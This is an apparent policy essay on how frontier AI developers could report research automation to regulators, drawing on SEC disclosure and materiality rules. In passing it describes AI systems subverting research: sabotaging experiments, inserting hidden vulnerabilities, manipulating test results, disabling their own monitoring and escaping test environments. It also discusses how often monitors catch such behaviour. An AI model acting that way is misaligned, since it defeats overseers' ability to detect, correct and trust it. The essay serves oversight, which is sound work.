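### The metrics most worth requiring

Americans for Responsible Innovation would put compute distribution first among the measures. A developer uses its computing clusters to train models, run experiments, test models, serve customers and run the agents its own staff use. Chan and colleagues would have it report how much compute goes to each. If internal agents take a growing share relative to the models that serve customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two also helps to separate automation from the company's general growth. Developers already track compute closely to control costs, but they would still need a consistent way to sort it, perhaps with software that labels each cluster job and each agent's log.

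Compute use can change without a change in the amount of work done, though. If a developer made its agents twice as efficient, the same research would take half the compute, and a reader might think that automation had fallen. Two developers may also classify the same job differently. And compute figures reveal so much about strategy that in 2024 many developers stopped publishing how much they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

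Capital share is simpler to calculate. It is the percentage of total research spending, including salaries, that goes to research compute. A developer that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75 per cent. As AI takes over work that people used to do, the share should rise. But if the developer adds a training run costing $4 billion, the share rises to 87.5 per cent even though people and AI divide the work as before. Changes in chip prices, or waste, can also move it. A regulator that also had the compute distribution could see whether the extra money went to training or to internal agents.

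Neither measure covers the decisions that matter most, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide compute between teams, and whether to deploy a model. Chan and colleagues propose that staff fill in a short survey each time they make such a decision. Staff would tick whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted without much change, or raised a risk that altered the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A developer could add these questions to its existing sign-off procedure. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't record whether the decision was good.

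How researchers spend their time could show whether their daily work is being automated. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI system and reviewing its output. A large shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The hours spent on review would be some evidence about oversight, but a drop could mean either that people review faster or that they have stopped reading carefully. The software would miss any thinking done away from the screen, and employees may reasonably object to it. A regulator could leave this metric out of the first reports and ask for aggregate figures once a tolerable method exists.

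Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tries to undermine the research itself, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden vulnerability into code or manipulating a test result. For each incident, the developer would record what the system did, in what setting, how staff found out, how serious it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. It is difficult to judge whether the system was pursuing a goal, and to decide what counts as an incident. A larger problem is that developers can count only the incidents they detect. If the count rises from five one quarter to ten the next, the cause could be worse behaviour or better monitoring. The developer should therefore report the count alongside the results of its sabotage tests, which measure how often its monitoring catches a model told to misbehave. These results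 might not match the detection rate for real incidents, because a model acting on its own might hide its behaviour better or worse than one following instructions.

Chan and colleagues suggest four of these for confidential reporting to governments: compute distribution, capital share, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. These four are a sensible core for a first filing. Permission lists would take little work to add, since a developer that runs agents has already decided what they may do. However, the lists record policy, and a required human approval may be perfunctory in practice.

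All of these metrics could miss the most important change. AI might do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as choosing the research direction, still limits the pace. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the reported figures. A filing therefore needs a measure of progress itself, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, and a written account of what still depends on people.

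Developers have started to offer another measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. OpenAI published its pretraining loss trend in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's trend in December and discussed the drawbacks of basing limits on this measure. Pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so a developer could make large gains from reinforcement learning without any change in its loss.

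### How Anthropic built its own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed set of figures so far, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

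The headline figure is that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. It organised them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

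The ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26 per cent figure refers to the fifth level, "led", at which AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude reached full autonomy on none of the tasks. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above the fourth level, at which AI and people collaborate.

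This method covers all research, including the parts that don't involve code, and another developer could copy it. But the headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between collaborative and AI-led work. Anthropic puts nearly all the work in one of those two categories, so a slightly more generous grader could reclassify a large share of it as AI-led without any change in how people work. A fixed scale doesn't prevent this if the grader changes, and the graders are Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the figures, says outside checks would need a common method and a grader from a third party or another developer. Any definition must also fix how much each task counts, because leading a hundred minor debugging tasks is not the same as leading the design of one training run.

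"Oversight" can mean very different things, as the reported figures show. Park reports that in August automated monitoring covered 100 per cent of agents' actions, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on one internal platform alone. The system checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. IT之家 adds that about 50 of those go to a person. If a law required only the percentage of activity under oversight, a developer with this arrangement would probably report 100 per cent, even though people review very few of the transcripts. The block rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous actions the system missed, so a filing should include the system's detection rate on known misbehaviour.

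Anthropic reported that safety research took 6 per cent of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-led research. It points out that safety work usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share understates the effort. A single training run can also use most of a cluster's compute and skew a one-week figure, so a quarterly report should cover the whole quarter.

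When OpenAI released its own figures in September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about the system's capability, and would be true whether staff used it for 2 per cent of the company's research or 80 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as much as measures such as code written and experiments run. In November it published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) article, organised around inputs, process and outputs, with headings that include agent use relative to labour costs and how researchers divide their time. These two are close to metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Developers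 and outside researchers are thus beginning to agree on what to measure, but they hardly agree yet on how to measure it.

### Similar activity, very different numbers

The figures below all concern how AI has changed a developer's work. The September and third-quarter rows come from Infobae's account of Anthropic's filing, and the Google DeepMind row comes from Decrypt.

| Developer and period | Figure | What it counts |
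|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude leads |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per day by a typical engineer, against 2024 |
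| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | Over 45 times | Daily code contributed per engineer, against 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times | Researchers' median estimate of their own output with AI, against having no AI |

The two highest percentages for Anthropic may differ because Claude wrote more code by September, because the company counted more kinds of code, or both. A footnote in *When AI builds itself* explains a similar earlier gap. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90 per cent or more of the code, including scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80 per cent covers only lines merged into production. It also counts every line that the company cannot attribute to Claude as not Claude's, though some of those lines come from other automatic tools. The footnote is a good model for a filing because it gives both figures and explains why they differ.

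The multiples for code per engineer are more puzzling, because they rose from 8 to over 45 in one quarter. Output may have grown more than fivefold, "contributed" code may include work that never reaches the main codebase, or the later figure may be an average while the earlier one described the typical engineer. Even within *When AI builds itself*, the eightfold increase has two baselines, 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another. These should give different multiples, because output per engineer was flat until it started climbing in 2025.

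The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Anthropic took 129 moments in research sessions where a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic published both results and explained how it picked the cases. If it had published only the first result, readers would have formed a very different idea of the models' judgement.

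None of these multiples measures how fast AI itself is improving. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half 45 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the engineer gets through the week's work slightly less than twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Google DeepMind, where AI also writes most of the production code, reported no significant speed-up in its progress.

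### What a productivity claim means

The fourfold figure from staff drew the sharpest criticism when Anthropic first used it, in the technical report on its Mythos Preview model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that outsiders could not tell what the company meant. Redwood, an AI safety research group, distinguishes four things that a claimed gain might refer to:

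- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now;
- how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, to achieve the same;
- how much longer the past week's work would have taken without AI;
- what fraction of the work AI does.

A fourfold gain means much more in the first sense than in the others, because four times as many people get in each other's way, and some of last week's work was only worth doing because AI made it easy. The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest measure to convert. Redwood Research has guessed that a company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code gets less than a twofold gain from its engineers, rather than the tenfold gain that simple arithmetic suggests, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code.

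Redwood also estimated how a true fourfold gain in the first sense would affect AI progress. Its model calculates research progress as labour speed to the power of 0.55 multiplied by experimental compute to the power of 0.45. Quadrupling labour speed with the same compute would therefore make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so AI progress overall would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood doesn't think labour speed had actually quadrupled, and its low-confidence guess was that it had risen to about 1.55 times its earlier level.

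The answer depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody knows well. Redwood considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The same fourfold gain would speed up AI progress by about a third at 0.3 and slightly more than double it at 0.7. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. In Redwood's central model, a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. If the survey had measured labour speed, Anthropic's reading and Redwood's would have very different implications for safety, but Redwood suspects that the survey mostly captured a general impression.

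It asked Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people spent on it and what the company's leaders believed, stated in defined terms. It also suggested that a third party run the survey. *When AI builds itself* later supplied part of this. In the poll, 130 research staff compared their output on projects they would have pursued anyway with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic said it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than staff reported, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. A law could require that kind of detail for every survey figure, but it shouldn't rely on surveys for its main measure, since staff can sincerely misjudge how much faster they work.

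### Rules for figures that companies define themselves

Securities regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, because companies often describe their performance with figures they define themselves. Suppose a company has a net profit of $10 million under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). It might announce an "adjusted" profit of $50 million that leaves out $30 million of restructuring costs and $10 million of share awards to staff. This is a non-GAAP measure, a financial figure that departs from the accounting rules. In 2003, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed after the Enron scandal, the SEC adopted two sets of requirements for such measures.

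Regulation G applies whenever a public company discloses a non-GAAP measure, including in a press release or on a call with investors. The company must also present the most comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation of the two. In this example, the reconciliation starts at $10 million and adds back each excluded cost to reach $50 million. For filings, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K also requires the company to give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence and explain why the adjusted one is useful. SEC staff object when a company leads with the adjusted figure or sets it in bolder type. Item 10(e) also bars a company from calling a cost non-recurring if a similar one arose in the past two years or is likely to arise in the next two.

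Key performance indicators, such as daily users or sales per square foot, fall outside those requirements because they are not financial measures. In guidance issued in January 2020, the SEC said it expects a company to define each metric clearly and explain how the metric is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. The company should also consider disclosing any important estimates or assumptions behind the metric. If it changes its method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affects the figures, and it may need to recalculate earlier figures. The guidance leaves much of this to the company's judgement of what is material.

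Copying these rules category by category would give automation metrics the same weaker treatment as counts of users. A better statute would make the definitions and notice of changes in the 2020 guidance compulsory, and add reconciliation and equal prominence from the 2003 rules. It would also keep the question of how management uses a metric. If a developer publishes a figure that none of its managers look at, the regulator should ask which figures they do look at.

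Companies can reconcile their own earnings figures to GAAP profit, but research automation has no equivalent standard measure. The regulator would have to create one by defining a short set of required figures. Developers could still publish other figures if they explained how each one related to the corresponding required figure. For example, Anthropic could keep publishing its 26 per cent figure and show how the same work appears under the official categories.

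### Whether the non-GAAP rules reduced misleading figures

The best-known study of the 2003 rules, *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008), looks at the costs that companies left out of their adjusted earnings. Leaving out a one-off cost gives investors a fair picture of the underlying business, but leaving out a recurring cost makes the company look more profitable than it is. Kolev and colleagues found that after the SEC stepped in, excluded costs were more often one-offs. Companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had tended to have the worst exclusions. *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) also found improvements, but modest ones.

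Kolev and colleagues then separated "special items", such as restructuring charges, from other exclusions, and found that the quality of the special items had declined. They suspect that managers had moved recurring expenses into that category, where excluding them would look more legitimate. The rules seem to have reduced misleading figures overall but given companies a reason to relabel some costs.

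The rules reached nearly all public companies at once, soon after Enron, so greater caution among boards and auditors may explain part of the improvement. But a general rise in caution does not easily explain the relabelling. The relabelling suggests that, in automation reports, developers could most easily manipulate the categories that make a figure look better, such as "routine" changes that need no review. The regulator should define those categories itself and ask developers to report how much they put in each.

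### One thousand code changes

Imagine a developer that merges 1,000 changes of equal length into its research code in a quarter. People wrote 80 of them and AI wrote the other 920. A person redirected the AI while it worked on 800 of those, and the AI finished the remaining 120 with no guidance after the initial request. A person may or may not have read each change before it was merged.

| How the change came about | Changes | A person read the code | Nobody read the code |
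|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| AI wrote it and a person steered | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| AI wrote it without steering | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |

The developer can truthfully tell investors that AI wrote 92 per cent of its code, and tell a worried regulator that AI completed only 12 per cent of changes without human steering. It might not mention that it merged a third of the code without anyone reading it, the figure that matters most for oversight. A person steered most of those unread changes, so a low figure for unsteered work doesn't guarantee careful review.

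The word "steering" also needs a boundary. Suppose that a person made the initial request for 100 of the 120 unsteered changes and an AI system came up with the other 20 itself. If the request counts as steering, the unsteered share falls from 12 per cent to 2. A regulator could prevent the confusion with a definition such as this:

> The **unsteered share of code changes** covers all changes merged during the quarter in the repositories that the developer uses to build, test or monitor its AI models. It is the percentage of those changes for which an AI system wrote all the code and no person edited it or gave the system any instruction or correction after the initial request. Approving or rejecting the finished change does not count as steering.

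The developer would report in one table the share of code changes that AI systems wrote entirely, the share that people wrote entirely and the share to which both contributed. It would list changes it can't classify in a separate row, rather than adding them to whichever category suits it, so that the rows add up to 100 per cent. For each row, the table would also show how many changes a person read in full before the merge and how many began with a request from an AI system.

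Any claim that AI wrote 92 per cent of the code would then need a short reconciliation to the official figure, subtracting the 800 changes that a person steered from the 920 that AI wrote to leave 120. The developer should give the same breakdown by lines of code, because in a count of changes a thousand tiny fixes can outweigh one rewrite of the training system. If the developer later added experimental scripts to the count, it would have to report that quarter under both the old and new methods and explain why it had switched.

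## Deciding what change triggers a report

Quarterly figures, however well a law defines them, cannot show a regulator what has happened since the last filing. The four-day report that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would fill that gap, but the blueprint does not define the "material shift" that would trigger it and is inconsistent about when the four days begin. In the main text, they begin when the developer discovers the shift, but in the table of filings, they begin when the change occurs. According to the table, the report would cover automation "gains". It is unclear whether a developer would have a gain to report if its staff stopped reviewing half of what its agents produce but the agents did no more work than before.

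A workable rule would also specify which metric has to change, by how much, over what period and from what baseline. It would specify whose discovery counts, since an engineer may notice a change three weeks before any executive hears of it. The group would leave measurement rules to the regulator, so it may have left some of these details out deliberately. Whoever fills them in can draw on decades of court decisions about which facts are material.

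### Total mix, probability and magnitude

In 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. They disclosed the stake and the nominees, but not that National's president chaired TSC's board. A lower court found the omission material because a reasonable shareholder "might" have considered the fact important.

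In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low and adopted the test that securities law still uses, a substantial likelihood that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder. The Court also described such a fact as one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The fact does not have to change anyone's vote. TSC's shareholders already knew that National had a lot of influence over the board, so the Court would not declare the missing job title material without a trial.

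The Court worried that under a lower standard, managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivia. An agency supervising five developers can read much more than an ordinary shareholder, so it could reasonably use the "might" standard that the Court rejected. The total mix of information available to the agency would also differ from a shareholder's. If a developer had said in its last quarterly filing that its agents would soon use much more compute, the regulator would learn little from a second report when they did, but it would learn a lot from a report of the same increase without that warning. But a developer can't know what the regulator has learned elsewhere, so the test should depend on what that developer has already filed.

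Twelve years later, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an event that may never happen is material. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering. Its board then endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed, holding that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. Evidence of likelihood could include board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Talks about buying a small company can be material at an early stage, even though most such talks fail, because a merger would end the company's independent existence.

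By the same reasoning, a developer's plan to let agents start large training runs without human approval could be material before any agent did so. A decision by senior managers or a compute budget for the agents might be evidence of this. The blueprint's word "shift" suggests that the developer would report only after the change, so the regulator could not ask questions beforehand.

Probability and magnitude are harder to weigh when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because even a tiny probability can make a change look material, and developers would have to report almost everything. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to consider how bad the consequences could be only after something concrete has happened, such as an incident or a management decision.

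That fact need not be statistically conclusive. In 2011 the Supreme Court heard a case about Matrixx, a drug company that had received reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy Zicam. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the Court agreed that such reports could be material without a statistically significant link. Similarly, three cases of an AI system sabotaging an experiment would be weak evidence of how often this happens, but a safety regulator would want to hear about each one.

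### Percentages and known trends

Accountants long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 per cent was immaterial. In 1999 the SEC's staff said in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 that companies and auditors could use a percentage as a first step but could not rely on it alone. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or raises managers' pay. Similarly, a one-point rise in automation could matter if it took a developer past a limit in its own safety framework, as could a one-point fall in monitoring if it left the most capable model unwatched.

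Item 303 of Regulation S-K covers slower changes. It requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on the company's results. Under SEC guidance from 1989, management first asks whether a known trend is reasonably likely to materialise. If it is not, the company doesn't have to disclose it. If management can't tell, it must assume the trend will materialise and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

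A similar duty would suit research automation, because much of the change is gradual. If staff read 60 per cent of AI-written code in one quarter, 56 per cent in the next and then 52 per cent, no single fall would look like a reportable event. The developer should explain the decline in its quarterly filing and state where management expects it to lead. But Item 303 covers only trends that management knows about. A developer that never measured its review rate would have no trend to report, so a duty to report trends works only alongside a list of required metrics.

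### Experience with the 2023 cybersecurity rule

The closest precedent for reporting sudden changes in automation is the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 18 December 2023. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. At first, many companies filed without having decided. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* found that seven of the ten companies that had filed by 15 March 2024 were unsure whether their incident was material. Only one, the clothing company VF Corp., stated a material impact.

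VF's filing shows how little an early report may contain. The company knew that its operations had suffered but didn't know whether its finances would. In January 2024, SEC staff asked it for more detail on the effects, including any on its reputation and supplier relations. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, reports that VF amended the filing two weeks later and added no new material impacts.

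On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance published guidance that companies should use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. A company that wanted to disclose an incident it had not found material should use Item 8.01, a general item for other events. Debevoise counted the filings before and after the guidance.

| | Before the guidance | After it, to the end of 2024 |
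|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that named a material impact in their first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies disclosing a cyber incident under Item 8.01 | 6 (from January 2024) | 28 |

The guidance seems to have made the mandatory item more informative. Before it, about one filer in eight reported a material impact at the outset, and afterwards more than half did, though the numbers are small. Total disclosures under both items stayed about the same, at between four and five a month before the guidance and about five a month after it. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), whose count starts in April 2024, found a similar preference for the voluntary item, which 26 companies used, compared with 15 that used Item 1.05.

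Reviewers disagree about the quality of the filings. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings than the level of hacking would suggest, and those contained minimal detail. Greenberg Traurig found that later filings included more about the affected systems and stolen data. Both may be right, since the earliest filings contained so little that later ones could improve and still lack detail.

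An automation law could avoid the initial confusion by providing two kinds of notice from the start, one for changes that meet the legal test and one for changes the developer is still assessing. Mixing the two would do less harm in a confidential system, because no investor would misread a filing and sell shares. But officials would still find it hard to know which reports need attention first.

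AT&T's filing of July 2024 shows the limits of a test based on what matters to investors. Hackers had taken call and text records for nearly all of its customers. AT&T reported the theft under Item 1.05 but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to do material harm to its finances. When SEC staff questioned its use of that item, AT&T argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impacts to describe. The staff disagreed. The theft mattered to those customers regardless of its effect on AT&T's profits. A developer whose agents escaped a test environment might likewise suffer no measurable loss, so an automation law should not make the duty to report depend on harm to the company.

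Trade associations want the SEC to rescind the cybersecurity rule. According to LexBlog, they argue that it produces premature and less useful disclosures and exposes companies to lawsuits over incomplete early statements. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to define an incident more narrowly, as bank regulators do. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks that any changes also apply to foreign companies that file in the United States. The complaint about lawsuits matters much less for confidential reports to a regulator, because shareholders would not see them. The complaint about premature reports still applies, because engineers may have to stop investigating an incident to brief lawyers.

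### When the clock should start

Under the cybersecurity rule, a company that discovers an incident must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material, as Mondaq's *SEC Staff Makes Clear That Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures Under Item 1.05* explains. The four business days for reporting begin only once the company decides that the incident is material. A company that would rather not report therefore has a reason to keep deliberating.

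The median time from detecting an incident to reporting it under Item 1.05 was 4.5 business days, and nearly half of the companies that filed did so within four. The average was 7.88, so a few took much longer. Debevoise could measure only companies that filed, so the figures exclude any company that spent months deciding whether its incident was material and concluded that it was not.

Other laws count the deadline from when a company learns of an incident. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, and lets it supply the details in stages. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. Under these rules a company gains nothing by delaying a decision about materiality, though its first report may be incomplete or wrong. Early reports were often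 incomplete under the SEC's rule too. Half of the companies that used Item 1.05 later amended their filings, including one that had blamed a foreign state and then found the attackers were a criminal gang.

For research automation, the reporting deadline could run from discovery when an event has a date, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring. Discovery would mean the point when any employee responsible for research or safety learns of the event. Nobody discovers a slow rise in the share of work that agents do on a particular day, so for metrics the deadline could run from the first scheduled measurement that passes a set limit. The developer would send a short notice within four business days and a fuller account within, say, 30. If the developer needed to judge whether something was material, the statute could limit the time for that judgement too.

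The law should also require the developer to decide in advance who judges whether a change must be reported. In January 2021 hackers attacked the bank Flagstar, which reported that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' data. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in 2024 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The people responsible for disclosure had been receiving regular updates, but the bank's procedures did not specify which factors to consider, who should judge materiality or how to record the decision. A developer could fix the same weakness cheaply by naming a responsible officer and keeping a log, which examiners could read, of the changes it considered and chose not to report.

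### Fixed thresholds and open standards

A fixed threshold is easy to apply and check. An open standard, such as materiality, can cover events that nobody anticipated, but it relies on the judgement of a company that may prefer silence. There is some evidence that companies use this freedom to hide the worst news. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6 per cent if the company had withheld it. This gap may overstate how selective managers were, because the study could include only the withheld attacks that came to light, and serious attacks are more likely to do so. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment.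 Still, a materiality standard should produce the opposite result, because it requires companies to disclose the attacks that matter most to investors.

In *Basic*, the Supreme Court objected that any test which treats a single fact as decisive "must necessarily be over- or underinclusive". That objection has less force against fixed reporting triggers, because Basic had made false statements and the Court noted that the case concerned the accuracy of disclosure, not its timing. A threshold that excused lies about anything below it would be a bad rule, but under a threshold for filing a report, the developer would still have to tell the truth about smaller changes whenever it spoke of them. Form 8-K uses fixed triggers for many events, so nobody has to decide whether a chief executive's departure is material.

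The SEC currently leans towards open-ended standards. When it proposed in May to rescind its climate disclosure rules, it wanted disclosure duties to be "guided by materiality as the North Star" (SEC, 2026). It aimed to spare companies costly reports that investors may not need. A safety regulator with five filers has more reason to worry that companies will fail to report something than that they will report too much.

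For research automation, the best rule would probably combine specific triggers with an open standard. The regulator would set numerical limits for a few metrics and list some events that always require a report. These events could include removing a human approval step from a type of high-stakes decision, letting agents start large training runs, a failure of the agent monitoring system, and exceeding a limit in the developer's own safety framework. Most of these leave a dated record inside the company. The open standard would cover any other change that a safety regulator might consider important, so developers would use their own judgement only for changes that the specific triggers missed.

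### A rise from 18 to 24 per cent

Suppose the share of a developer's research compute used by autonomous agents rises from 18 to 24 per cent in one quarter. One rule could require a report when the share changes by at least five percentage points. Another could require a report when it changes by at least 25 per cent of its previous level. The rise is six points, or a third of the earlier figure, so the developer would have to report under both rules.

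A reasonable regulator might or might not care that the agents' share of research compute rose from 18 to 24 per cent, depending on the cause. Suppose the developer used 100 units of research compute in the first quarter, 18 of them for agents. If the total stays at 100 and the agents now use 24, they have a third more compute, which is probably worth knowing. The share also rises to 24 per cent if the agents still use 18 units but the total falls to 75 because a large project run by people ends. If the total instead doubles to 200, a 24 per cent share means the agents use 48 units, more than two and a half times as many as before. The numerical rules treat all three cases alike, so a report should give the amounts of compute as well as the share.

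The two numerical rules give different results when the starting share is very low or very high. A change that matters can also trigger neither rule.

| Change over one quarter | Five-point rule | 25 per cent relative rule | Would a safety regulator want to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% to 24%, agents' own compute up by a third | Report | Report | Probably, unless an earlier filing predicted it |
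| 18% to 24%, only because other research shrank | Report | Report | Probably not urgently |
| 4% to 8% | No report | Report | Probably, because agents' share has doubled |
| 60% to 66% | Report | No report | Depends on which work people gave up |
| 18% to 22%, and staff stop reviewing the agents' experiments | No report | No report | Yes, at once |

In the last case the compute figure is nearly irrelevant, so a listed event or an open standard would have to trigger the report. Requiring a report when either numerical rule applies would cover the third and fourth cases. This would produce some unnecessary reports, but each would take an official an hour or so to read, while a missed report could leave the agency unaware of a large change for months.

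Slow growth is another problem. If agents' share goes from 18 to 22 to 26 to 30 per cent in successive quarters, it grows by two thirds without ever rising by five points or by a quarter of its previous level in a single quarter. The simplest remedy is to measure from the last level that triggered a report, or from the first filing if none has. Both rules would then require a report when the share reached 26 per cent.

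The measurement period matters as well. If a developer calculates the share only at the end of each quarter, the trigger adds little, because the quarterly filing will soon include the figure anyway. If it calculates the share every day, one big training run could trigger a report and its end could trigger another. A 28-day average, updated weekly, would be a sensible compromise. Even then, limits that suit one year may be useless the next. Anthropic's figure for AI-led research, a different metric, rose by about 25 points between February and August 2026. A five-point rule applied to it would have required roughly one report every five weeks, almost as often as monthly reporting.

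### How often to report

Quarterly filing is in dispute in securities law. In May the SEC (2026) proposed letting public companies file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of quarterly reports. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), every company that now files quarterly could choose this option, whatever its size, and the change would end a requirement more than five decades old.

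By 8 August, Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, had counted more than 170,000 original comment letters on the plan, 99.5 per cent of them opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, so the figure mostly measures how strongly opponents felt. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes warnings from the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies that less frequent filing would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*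 (2026).

The usual arguments for less frequent securities reporting, that quarterly filings are expensive and encourage managers to chase short-term profits, don't apply well to automation reports. The cost would be trivial for a developer that spends billions on compute, and a confidential filing would not move its share price. A better objection is that quarterly figures on a handful of metrics may be noisy. Officials can average noisy figures, but if developers report less often, some figures may never be collected, and officials could not recover them later.

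The case for reporting more often than quarterly is stronger. If automation reports followed the timetable of Form 10-Q, with 45 days to file, the regulator's latest figure could be four and a half months old by the time the next one arrived. If AI-led research rose as fast as it has at Anthropic, the true figure could by then be about 19 points higher. With semiannual reports and the same filing deadline, the gap could reach about 31 points, and annual reports would be nearly useless for early warning.

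Companies need about 40 days partly because their accountants have to close the books. A developer can get figures on agents' compute from its own logs much faster. The law could therefore require a short monthly report of a few automatically collected figures, due within about ten days, and keep the quarterly report for explanations, trends and measures that take more work, such as surveys and sabotage tests. It could also let the regulator change the interval without going back to Congress. The monthly reports could stop if progress slowed. If progress sped up sharply, even a month might be too long, and the regulator would depend on event reports and on staff inside the companies.

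## Preventing half-truths and selective presentation

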